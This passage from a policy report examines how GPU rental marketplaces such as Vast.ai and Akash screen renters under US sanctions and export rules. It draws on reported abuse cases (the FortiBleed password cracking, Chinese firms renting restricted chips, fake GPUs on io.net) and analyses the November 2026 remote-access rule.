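The user's own declaration costs nothing to collect and stops only honest people. It does have some legal value, since it gives the platform a clear reason to close an account and supports a claim against a customer who lied. SF Compute asks for a detailed declaration but gives no warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of its customers. Other methods can catch people who lie, but each needs a particular kind of information:

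| Method | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User's declaration | None | Relies on honesty |
| Blocking by network address | Address of the connection | Shows where a connection comes from, not who is using it |
| Name screening | A reliable name | Useless if the name is false or belongs to a front company |
| Wallet screening | Wallet address | Recognizes only wallets that somebody has linked to a listed person |
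| Refusal by a host | Renter's wallet, or the program | Depends on thousands of separate owners |

Blocking by network address is the easiest of these for a marketplace with a website. Vast.ai already records visitors' addresses, and comparing them with a table of countries would take little effort. But address blocking cannot enforce a rule about citizenship, because a platform would need an identity document to check that. Name screening has a similar problem. Homenode requires hosts to enter a name, which Overclock Labs could compare with OFAC's list in a fraction of a second, but hosts don't have to prove the name is theirs.

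Wallet screening suits platforms that take cryptocurrency. OFAC has included wallet addresses in some of its listings since 2018, and specialist firms trace payments from those wallets to others. Akash's auction, as Akash Network documents it, does not check wallets against any list. The managed console could screen its users before they reach the auction, but renters with their own wallets do not go through the console.

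An Akash host sees the renter's wallet address when the order appears, so it could refuse a particular wallet in advance, but it could reject a forbidden program only afterwards. Akash's developers have worked on tools for both. A proposed addition to the host software, *feat* (developers' shorthand for a new feature), would let a host keep a list of wallets it will not serve. Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding*, a request for money to improve a control panel for hosts, included the same function.

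Akash Network has been slow to develop content moderation. Its *Content Moderation Working Group* lists five meetings between December 2022 and February 2023, aimed at giving hosts control over what runs on their machines. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) then proposed a shared database of known offensive applications, sorted by region, which each host could adapt. Its stated purpose is to protect hosts' brands. The proposal was still a draft in late 2026, with a target date of December 31. It would not help enforce sanctions, because the database would list programs rather than people.

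Encryption limits what anyone can enforce by inspecting the workload. NEAR AI's staff cannot normally see what a customer runs in encrypted memory, according to the company's terms. The company can suspend a customer once it learns of a forbidden use, but it would have to learn of it from billing records, network traffic or an outside complaint. Training a competing model might look much like any other long job.

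### Payment firms and the BitPay settlement

A marketplace that accepts card payments gets some screening from other companies. The renter's bank has normally identified the cardholder, and Stripe, which processes cards for Vast.ai and SF Compute, has its own sanctions duties. Their checks cover who is paying, not who will use the GPUs or what for. A bank in a country that doesn't apply US sanctions may screen against different lists.

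Cryptocurrency payment firms such as BitPay, which Vast.ai uses, also sit between buyer and seller. BitPay receives the buyer's cryptocurrency and passes the value on to the merchant. For several years it checked merchants but not their buyers. On February 18, 2021, OFAC announced that BitPay would pay $507,375 to settle 2,102 apparent violations of US sanctions between 2013 and 2018. BitPay had let people apparently located in Crimea, Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Sudan and Syria buy from merchants in the United States and elsewhere. The purchases totaled about $129,000, an average of roughly $61 each.

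According to OFAC's account of the settlement, BitPay checked its merchants against the sanctions list but did not screen the location information it held about their buyers. It sometimes had a buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number, and from November 2017 it also had buyers' IP addresses. This information was enough for BitPay to notice many of these transactions.

When a renter pays a GPU marketplace through BitPay, the marketplace is the merchant and the renter is the buyer. BitPay had failed to screen buyers' locations, so a marketplace that relied on it in those years would have gotten no location screening of its renters. A $61 payment would be an ordinary GPU rental, covering about 30 hours on one H100 at an assumed $2 an hour.

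BitPay then began blocking IP addresses from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and checking buyers' postal and email addresses when it had them. It also began requiring photo identification and a selfie from buyers paying an invoice of $3,000 or more. If that threshold still applies, a renter could pay Vast.ai's $5 minimum deposit without this identity check, but would need to pass it to pay a single invoice of $11,520 for the month on eight H100s priced earlier.

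The penalty was small compared with the statutory maximum of about $620 million. OFAC started from $2,255,000 and reduced it partly because BitPay was a small business that had trained its staff, cooperated and fixed the problem. BitPay still paid almost four times the value of the transactions. Blocking network addresses would cost a marketplace much less than that, so the settlement is a good reason to do at least the cheap checks. It is weaker evidence that a platform that collects almost no information would be treated the same way, since OFAC's complaint was mainly that BitPay had the data.

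When a renter pays from a wallet into Akash's escrow account, no firm like Stripe or BitPay handles the payment. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar-pegged tokens, can still freeze tokens held in a listed wallet, but Akash's own token, AKT, has no issuer that can do this. An exchange that sold the renter the tokens would not know that the renter later spent them on GPUs.

### Who answers for a breach

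Vast.ai's renters contract with Vast.ai Inc., which also handles their data under the same contract, according to its *Data Processing Agreement*. TensorDock also contracts with renters and has a separate agreement with hosts. OFAC can penalize a company like this for serving a customer in an embargoed place even if it didn't know where the customer was, because civil liability under US sanctions does not require knowledge or intent. The company's knowledge does affect the size of the penalty.

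Responsibility on Akash is spread over several parties. The Decentralized Cloud Foundation operates the main website, according to Akash Network's *Privacy Policy*, while Overclock Labs runs Homenode. The ledger's software matches renters with hosts, who supply the hardware and electricity. A host might be a hobbyist with one graphics card and no compliance staff. A renter with their own wallet might deal with neither the foundation nor Overclock Labs. If that renter were in Iran and the host in Texas, the host would be most clearly in breach, because it would be exporting a service to Iran.

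The BitPay settlement suggests that Akash hosts face more sanctions risk than they appear to. Hosts can see the network address from which a renter connects, and such addresses were among the data BitPay held but did not check. OFAC would probably be more lenient with a hobbyist than with a payment company, but a data center renting out hundreds of GPUs through Akash could not count on that leniency.

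Render has an identifiable organization to approach, because Dispersed, its AI branch, names Render Network Foundation as the network's representative in its terms for renters. As a Cayman foundation, it is not automatically subject to US sanctions in the way a Delaware company is, but OFAC can penalize foreign organizations that cause a US person to break them. Dispersed warns hosts in its terms that it has not run background checks on renters and that some may be "bad actors", and it gives renters the same warning about hosts. Dispersed approves hosts before they join, but this approval evidently does not involve a background check.

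Contracts can also shift the cost of a breach from one party to another. Homenode hosts agree to cover Overclock Labs' losses from anyone's use of the service through a device the host owns, whether or not the host helped. On a plain reading, that could include claims over what a renter did on the host's card. Overclock Labs limits its own liability to $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. These clauses settle who pays whom in a private dispute, but they do not stop OFAC from penalizing Overclock Labs for its own breaches.

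### What the Tornado Cash case settled

If nobody runs the part of a marketplace that matches hosts with renters, a government might try to sanction the software itself. The Treasury did this with Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose is whose. On August 8, 2022, OFAC added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, along with the programs' blockchain addresses. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

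Six users sued the Treasury, and a federal court in Texas ruled against them in August 2023. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law OFAC had relied on lets it block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that nobody can own a program that no one can change, remove or stop others from using, so it isn't property. They also rejected the argument that the programs were a service, because a service involves human effort and these programs run without any. They held that Congress would have to change the law if it was out of date.

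The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It said it was using its discretion, given the novel legal questions, and repeated its concern about North Korean hacking. A month later the Texas court held that the listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The ruling has limited application to compute rental because it covered only programs that nobody can alter, and Akash's software changes regularly. For example, Akash adopted its rule on notice periods in June 2026, and token holders can vote to adjust the limits. A court would first have to decide whether people who can jointly change a program also own it, a question the Fifth Circuit did not need to answer.

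Compute rental also depends on a person or firm, whereas Tornado Cash's programs ran without an operator. Akash's ledger only arranges a lease, and a host then runs a physical machine for a paying customer, which is a service in the ordinary sense. The Treasury could therefore penalize a host who served a listed person, even if it could not list Akash's auction. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it did not legalize dealing with the North Korean hackers themselves.

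Software developers did not gain complete protection either. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The prosecution relied partly on the fact that Storm and his partners controlled the website through which most people used Tornado Cash. Renting out GPUs is not money transmission, so the conviction has little direct bearing on Akash. The closest parallel is between that website and Akash's managed console, because a company that runs the usual way into a protocol has a harder time arguing that it only wrote the code.

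### How an abuse complaint travels

Sanctions screening happens before a rental, if at all, while most forbidden uses come to light afterwards, when somebody complains. Suppose a rented machine attacks a company's website. The complaint would normally travel like this:

1. The company finds the attacking machine's network address in its logs and looks up who operates it.
2. It writes to that operator's abuse desk. This is usually an internet provider or data center, which may never have heard of the marketplace.
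3. The operator forwards the complaint to its own customer, the host, and may threaten to disconnect it.
4. The host uses the time of the attack to work out which renter's job was responsible.
5. The host ends the job, reports the renter to the marketplace, or does both.
6. The marketplace, if a company runs it, decides whether to close the renter's account.

The host therefore tends to receive the complaint first, though it knows least about the renter. On Vast.ai, the host can't contact the renter without the company's help. Vast.ai can close the renter's account and end all the renter's jobs, including those on other hosts' machines. SF Compute gives itself and its service providers similar powers. Both may monitor use to investigate a violation and may suspend access immediately. Under SF Compute's *Supplier TOS*, the account holder is also responsible for anyone else who uses the account,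 even without permission.

A host on Akash can cut off a renter by itself, but only from its own machines. It reads the manifest, finds the renter's wallet address and closes the lease. Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management*, an older guide for hosts, explains that this stops the program and the payments but pauses the renter's deployment (the job as recorded on the ledger) rather than closing it. Only the renter can close the deployment and recover the deposit. The renter can also reopen it for bids, and other hosts are not automatically warned about what happened.

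A notice period makes it slower for a host to end a lease. Akash Network's *Reclamation* explains that hosts do not offer one by default, but renters can require it, and then only hosts that offer it can bid. The period starts only when the host records a notice on the ledger. In late 2026, Akash's standard command-line tool had no command for recording the notice, so Akash advised hosts not to offer the option unless they had another way to send it. The host still owns the machine, so it could presumably cut off an attack by stopping the program, but that would break its commitment and leave the lease open.

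Akash now gives renters a reason when a host closes their lease. It added this because renters tended to blame the host even when their own money had run out, and it finished the work in June 2026, according to Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024). Hosts have no reason code for abuse, so an attacker whose lease was closed would probably see the same "unspecified" reason as an innocent renter whose host had changed its mind.

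Whether a platform can recognize a banned renter who returns depends on what identifying information it already has. Overclock Labs does not allow anyone it has previously removed to use Homenode, but it identifies hosts by a name, an email address and a wallet, none of which it promises to verify. Vast.ai can compare payment details and network addresses across accounts, which should catch careless people. MicroDC is best placed to recognize returning users because it has a government document and a live image of each one. An Akash host can recognize a wallet it has blocked, but it cannot reliably tell whether a new wallet belongs to the same person.

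None of the platforms discussed here reports in these documents how many accounts it has banned, sanctions matches it has found or complaints it has received, so the documents don't show how often a clause leads to a refusal. Akash comes closest to allowing an outside count, because its public ledger records a reason code for every lease a host closes. But abuse has no code of its own, so a count of the "unspecified" closures would mix it with every other reason that lacks one.

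## Reported cases of abuse and restricted access

Marketplaces publish little about the accounts they close, so outsiders learn about abuse mainly from cases documented by security firms or journalists. Some cases involved renters who used the hardware for something harmful or restricted, while others involved abuse by hosts, which checks on renters would not have prevented.

### Password cracking on Vast.ai

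The best-documented abuse by renters became public in June 2026. A criminal group had been collecting logins for FortiGate firewalls, Fortinet devices that control traffic between an organization's network and the internet. The group left one of its servers open to anyone with a browser, and the security researcher Volodymyr "Bob" Diachenko drew attention to it. The press named the campaign FortiBleed.

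CloudSEK's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* (2026) describes 319 files on the server, including the group's tools and logs. The logs list six machines rented from Vast.ai, three with four GPUs and three with eight, for a total of 36 GPUs. CloudSEK's conclusion mentions about 45 GPUs, but the list of machines supports the lower figure. SOCRadar's *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026) also reports log files from setting up the Vast.ai machines, so there is little doubt that the rental happened.

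The group used the GPUs to crack passwords. Many systems store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can directly unscramble. Someone with a stolen hash can still test guesses against it, which GPUs do very quickly. SpyCloud (2026) dates the cracking system to May 31, 12 days after the earliest activity in its data, and recovered about 176,000 hashes that the group was processing. SOCRadar recorded 172 successes against one type of hash by June 15.

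InfoStealers' *Supercomputing on a Credit Card* estimates that renting the 36 GPUs cost about $14.40 an hour, or under $350 a day, assuming that all were RTX 4090s at 40 cents an hour each. Buying the cards at an assumed $2,000 each would have cost $72,000. Despite its title, the article cites no record of how the group paid.

Early reports exaggerated the damage. The widely repeated figure of about 21,000 affected domains came from the group's own catalog of devices, which often listed a contractor or reseller instead of the device's owner. CloudSEK found 918 organizations whose internal traffic the group had captured, and 148 confirmed compromises.

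In at least one serious theft, however, the group copied more than 12,000 files from a Turkish defense contractor, including sensitive military documents, according to a record SpyCloud found. SOCRadar dates a theft from a defense contractor to June 15, the same day as the 172 cracked hashes. But SpyCloud says the group entered the network with a captured login session, which requires no password, and then used an administrator's account. The group may have cracked that account's password on the rented GPUs, or the GPUs may have played no part in the theft.

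The campaign also continued after the discovery of the server. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reports that the two agencies counted more than 86,000 compromised devices in October. They warned that ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, were using the stolen access.

The CloudSEK, SpyCloud and InfoStealers reports include no response from Vast.ai and do not establish whether the company noticed the jobs or closed any accounts. Asking for a passport might not have stopped this group, because people who deal in stolen logins can probably get stolen documents too, and they could have rented elsewhere. A check would still have slowed them down and given investigators a record to trace in addition to whatever Vast.ai already held.

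Even a rule that applied only to large customers might have covered the group. Running 36 GPUs around the clock uses 864 GPU-hours a day, so the group would have passed 5,760 GPU-hours, the equivalent of eight H100s running for 30 days, within a week. This assumes constant use and either a single account or a platform that links accounts. A host had much less to notice, since no machine had more than eight GPUs and security testers lawfully run similar software.

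In its early years, Vast.ai dealt with a more minor kind of abuse, in which people signed up only to mine cryptocurrency with the free credit. In *Vast.ai: Easy Docker-based Peer GPU Rental*, a fast.ai forum thread from when Nvidia's RTX 2080 was new, a company representative announced that new users would get $2 of credit instead of $20. Vast.ai might raise the amount again, depending on the balance between legitimate users and miners. The cut was a sensible response, since a document check could easily have cost more than the $2 credit.

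### Chinese developers and restricted chips

Password cracking is a crime regardless of where the GPUs come from, but Chinese companies' use of restricted Nvidia chips has not necessarily been illegal. For years, US law limited the sale of these chips to China but in most cases did not limit their rental abroad.

On August 26, 2024, The Wall Street Journal published Raffaele Huang's *China's AI Engineers Are Secretly Accessing Banned Nvidia Chips*, which Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* quotes at length. The article focuses on Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100 chips. In June 2024, Aw's company installed more than 300 of the servers in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them.

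In these deals, the buyer paid in cryptocurrency, and the contract was stored on a blockchain that identified the parties by strings of letters and numbers instead of names. Aw told the Journal that even he might not know who the buyer was. Chinese companies often further obscured their identities by renting through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere. Even so, the Journal was able to report that the Brisbane customer was in Beijing.

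Servers of this type usually hold eight H100s, which would make about 2,400 GPUs, 300 times as many as in the earlier example. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Little about this case was decentralized, though. The Journal uses the phrase "decentralized GPU model" for selling scattered computing power, but Aw's servers were all in one data center and had a single set of backers. These accounts do not connect the servers to Vast.ai, Akash, io.net or Render. The case is good evidence that a large customer can rent a ready-made cluster through an anonymous contract, but it does not show that anyone assembled one from thousands of hobbyists' cards.

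Coinlive's *Heavy news breaks out from China and the United States*, a summary of the Journal's article, adds that such platforms had grown over the previous two years by collecting computers left idle after a cryptocurrency slowdown. According to Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution*, the number of Chinese customers had risen sharply since late 2023. Aw was raising money in Saudi Arabia and South Korea for a second cluster, which would use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent.

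Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* reports that lawyers told the Journal the buyers, sellers and middlemen were breaking no law, and that Nvidia declined to comment. The supplier could therefore have gone ahead even after a stricter identity check. Checking only the name on the contract would have turned up a legitimate company in Singapore, and checking who owned that company would have revealed its Chinese parent.

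Large cloud companies were in the same position. Their customer checks may have made the best chips harder for some Chinese firms to get, according to the Journal. But Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese customers at data centers outside China, so they could know who a customer was and still rent to it.

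The rentals that journalists have uncovered since then look more like ordinary business leases. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. They brought 80 terabytes of training data for about 300 servers that their employer had rented there. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) identifies the customer as INF Tech and the supplier as Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Indosat secured a customer before spending about $100 million on 2,304 GPUs.

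The Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026). This is 15 times as many GPUs as Aw's cluster probably had, and each is faster. Nvidia said its compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives products, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, but that statement doesn't cover the customers who rent the chips from those partners.

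INF Tech and ByteDance could sign contracts with suppliers who knew who they were, so they did not need an anonymous marketplace. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licenses for some of these arrangements. This may give customers that used to rent openly a reason to hide their identity, although paying from a crypto wallet would not conceal a purpose-built cluster of 36,000 GPUs.

### False GPUs on io.net

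Hosts can also cheat, and the most prominent case involved machines that did not exist. In April 2024, io.net was preparing to launch its token, and hosts expected an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to early participants. Anyone who could make a few computers look like thousands could collect far more than their share. Posing as many participants in this way is called a Sybil attack.

Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two ways false machines appeared on io.net. Some people offered virtualized GPUs, which exist as software rather than as separate cards. Somebody also exploited a leak of user IDs to display fake machines on the explorer, the public web page that lists io.net's hardware.

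Ahmad Shadid, then io.net's chief executive, said in an April 28 post that around April 18 staff noticed about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect. io.net announced that it would exclude virtual GPUs. By his account, the attackers kept finding new methods for several days as the company blocked earlier ones. The fakes were obvious to outsiders by April 27, when Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, posted four conflicting counts of io.net's GPUs, which Chainspot (2024) reproduces.

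| Number of GPUs | What the number refers to |
|---|---|
| About 1,800,000 | Fake GPUs that tried to connect around April 18, according to Shadid |
| 564,306 | The highest of Shkreli's figures, which he called unsupported |
| 69,415 | A total that Shkreli could not explain and that did not seem to change |
| 11,107 | Shkreli's own count from the explorer |
| 7,648 | The figure Shkreli got when he tried to rent |
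| 10,000 or 100,000 | Active connections after the purge, down from about 600,000 |

The two figures in the last row come from ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), which reports a fall to 10,000, and CryptoRank's *Io.net Clears Uncertainty About GPU Metadata*, which gives 100,000. The lower number is more believable because it is close to what Shkreli counted by hand. Neither figure measures how many GPUs were genuine, because honest hosts had to restart and update their software after the security changes, and those who had not done so also disappeared from the count.

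The purge also coincided with io.net's recording of who qualified for its first round of rewards, so some honest hosts suffered because of the attackers. io.net went ahead with a second round from May 1 to May 30, according to Uzmancoin's *io.net CEO confirms network spoofing attack*, and Shadid insisted that the attack would not delay the token.

Shadid had an obvious interest in blaming attackers for implausible numbers that io.net itself had displayed. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* presents his post as a reply to critics, so the 1.8 million figure in particular should be treated with caution. But the size of the gap does not depend on Shadid's account, since Shkreli's highest figure was about 74 times the number he got when he tried to rent.

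io.net added a firewall, several security patches and a proof-of-work test, in which a machine must complete a calculation to show that it has the hardware it claims. CryptoRank reports that the attacks intensified after the company introduced these measures. The stake that io.net later required from hosts makes faking more expensive. At the April 2025 minimum for a current Apple desktop chip, somebody who registered 1,000 false ones would have to put 200,000 tokens at risk.

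If io.net had checked hosts' identities and tied every account to a real person, it could have limited what each person collected and kept offenders from returning under new names. But a host with a verified name could still register ten GPUs and own only one, so io.net would still have needed the hardware tests.

### Hijacked machines and prying hosts

Hardware tests are bad at detecting when a host is renting out a real GPU that belongs to somebody else. A criminal who takes over other people's computers could in principle enroll them as hosts and collect the rent, and each machine would pass its benchmark. No well-documented case of this appears to exist on a GPU marketplace, but criminals have done something similar elsewhere.

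In 2026 the security firm Censys found an attacker taking over servers that ran ComfyUI, an AI image-generation program that people often install on powerful GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* reports that the captured machines mined cryptocurrency and joined a network that relays other people's internet traffic. According to The Hacker News' *Over 1000 Exposed ComfyUI Instances* (2026), the attacker probably planned to sell access to the machines as relays, which is a kind of unauthorized rental. The attacker also had a tool that diverted a competing group's earnings to the attacker's own wallet.

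CyberScoop reports that the security firm Oligo saw several criminal groups compete with one another and with legitimate users for computing power on servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. The groups disguised their software and hid their use of GPUs. More than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though Oligo had confirmed only some of them as vulnerable or compromised.

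Hijackers can also add large numbers of devices to a permissionless network. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet disrupted I2P, an anonymous communication network, when they tried to add 700,000 hijacked devices to it. These devices were real, unlike many of the machines in the io.net case, but one group controlled them.

Mining is probably an easier way to make money from a stolen GPU than renting it out. Mining needs no customers, while a marketplace host has to stay online for weeks and keep a paying renter satisfied on a computer whose owner may notice. Identity checks would matter more for stolen GPUs than they did for false ones. Vast.ai's identity verification for hosts should deter someone who has stolen the hardware, but Akash doesn't require such a check for hosting, nor does io.net for collecting rewards.

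The other danger from hosts is that they can read renters' files, as Vast.ai and Akash both acknowledge. Reported cases would be a poor measure of how often this happens, because a host can copy a file without interrupting the job and the renter may never find out. If a copied model turned up somewhere, the renter would want to know whose machine it had run on. Vast.ai doesn't share that information with renters, which Nanos and colleagues count against the platform. Verifying hosts' identities would therefore help the renter only if the marketplace agreed to release the host's name or a court ordered it to.

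### Abuse of conventional clouds

Strict customer checks have not kept criminals off the large clouds either. In a case reported in February 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to get into a company's Amazon Web Services account and gained administrator access within eight minutes. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes how they then turned to the AI models and GPUs available through the account. Even a perfect identity check by Amazon would not have stopped them, because the identity on file belonged to the victim.

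Other attackers open their own accounts, which Recorded Future (2026) lists among the trends in cloud abuse. Smaller hosting firms have a similar problem with rented virtual servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace reports attackers are hijacking SaaS accounts* (2025). The security firm Darktrace attributes the growth in abuse there to infrastructure that is fast, cheap and anonymous, which also describes some GPU marketplaces.

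Strict checks also keep out people who mean no harm. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *ClusterMAX 2.0* that they could not rent a GPU from Bitdeer, a Singapore-based cloud company, during their test because its KYC process was so demanding. They were professional reviewers with a business behind them, so a student would probably not have done better.

A handful of cases cannot show whether marketplaces are safer or more dangerous than the big clouds. The clouds have far more customers, and they also have security staff who look for misuse. A fair comparison would need the share of jobs that are abusive on both kinds of platform, and a platform that barely checks its renters cannot supply that figure.

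The way these cases became public suggests that others remain unreported. FortiBleed was exposed because the criminals left their server open, and the Brisbane cluster because Aw talked to a reporter. In the published accounts, no marketplace discovered either one by monitoring its renters. io.net did notice its false GPUs, but those came from hosts claiming rewards, and there were so many that anyone could see them on a public web page. A careful renter with 36 GPUs and a secured server would have left outsiders no comparable evidence.

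## What the law requires of a GPU marketplace

US law has no general requirement that a GPU marketplace identify its renters. Sanctions law forbids dealing with certain customers, but each company must work out how to recognize them. Export-control law barely applied to compute rental until November 19, 2026, when a Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect. The rule covers large amounts of computing supplied to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It is fairly easy to apply to a single data center but much harder for a platform with hundreds of hosts.

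### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

US export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technical know-how. A company that ships an H100 to Beijing exports an item, but if a customer in Beijing runs a program on an H100 in Brisbane, the chip stays in Australia. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, concluded in an advisory opinion that the controls did not cover supplying computing capacity in this way, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centers could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

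Lawyers could therefore tell The Wall Street Journal that nobody in deals like the Brisbane one was breaking the law. Buying chips was more restricted. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A seller thus needed a license to supply one H100 to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could usually rent thousands without a license. In May 2025, BIS warned cloud firms that they might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but cloud firms seldom know this about a customer.

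### The customer-identification proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have come close to a KYC requirement for marketplaces. It covered US firms that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing capacity on which customers run software they choose. Each firm would have had to determine whether each customer was American or foreign. It would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, postal and email addresses, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the network addresses they connected from. It would also have had to identify the ultimate owners of corporate customers, verify the information it received, and certify its identity-checking program to the department every year.

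The proposal covered free trials and set no minimum spending, so a foreign renter with $5 on Vast.ai would have faced the same questions as one with $5 million. A second part would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

US resellers would have had the same duties as other providers, and US providers would have had to make sure that their foreign resellers also identified their customers. The position of marketplaces is less clear, but the definition of a provider depended on offering the service, not on owning the machines, so Vast.ai would probably have counted. Render's original service might not have, because its customers upload scenes for a fixed set of programs. When a renter uses Akash with a wallet, the host is the closest thing to a provider, so a US hobbyist with one graphics card might have needed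 a written identification program. Most hosts outside the United States would have had no such duty.

The department took comments until April 29, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, which was the basis for the proposed requirement to report large training runs. The proposed identification requirements rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which he left in place. The department could therefore still finalize them, but companies don't have to follow them in the meantime.

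### Chip licenses and a bill in Congress

In January 2026 the department attached a KYC condition to chip sales, which it clearly could control. It had decided to consider licenses for exporting chips roughly in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The final recipient of the chips must use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access, such as access by parties that the department's end-user rules already bar. Applicants must also list certain remote users.

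This condition affects a marketplace only if a licensed buyer rents out its spare chips there. Such a host would struggle to comply on Vast.ai, which does not give hosts their renters' names.

The Remote Access Security Act would regulate remote access more directly, by adding it to the activities that the Commerce Department may control, alongside exports and transfers of the chips themselves. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 and another, by 369 votes to 22, on January 12, 2026. The Senate appears not to have voted on either by early December 2026. BIS's November rule relies on powers the agency already had.

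### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and BIS may change the rule in response.

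The rule adds a new license requirement for moving advanced chips, but does not classify renting them out as an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use them to give certain companies a significant volume of computing power. The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so renting through a middleman does not avoid it. BIS will decide applications case by case.

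The rule covers any company that is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Those countries include China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese ultimate parent is covered, but a French firm's office in Shanghai is not. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

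"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the export-control rating of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the count covers a single data center or several "linked data centers". At about 15,800 per H100, the threshold in H100s is:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

The same calculation gives about 2,260 RTX 4090s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, probably counts because its TPP is above 4,800, where the main category of controlled chips begins.

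The clusters in the reported cases differ enormously when measured this way:

| Cluster | GPUs | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiBleed group on Vast.ai | 36, assumed to be RTX 4090s | 190,000 | 0.016 |
| Brisbane | About 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips, rated as B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

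The password crackers would have been far below the threshold, whatever their nationality, while the three clusters that served Chinese companies are all well above it.

The threshold does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A data center that supplied 750 H100s to a Chinese company for a year would stay just below it. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times what the Brisbane cluster could have done in 30 days.

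The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data center abroad later begins to supply significant computing to covered companies, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, which could include a host who bought used servers. Data centers already supplying covered companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings, gives the deadline as February 17, 2027.

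A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster reads this requirement as also covering transfers within those countries. Someone in Malaysia may therefore need a license to sell an H100 to a host there, regardless of who will rent the chip.

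### Whether hosts on one platform are "linked"

Suppose a company with a Chinese parent rents 800 H100s through a marketplace, from 100 hosts abroad who own eight each. Together the GPUs have a TPP of about 12.6 million, which is over the threshold, but each host supplies only about 1 percent of it. Whether anyone needs a license depends on whether the 100 sites count as one.

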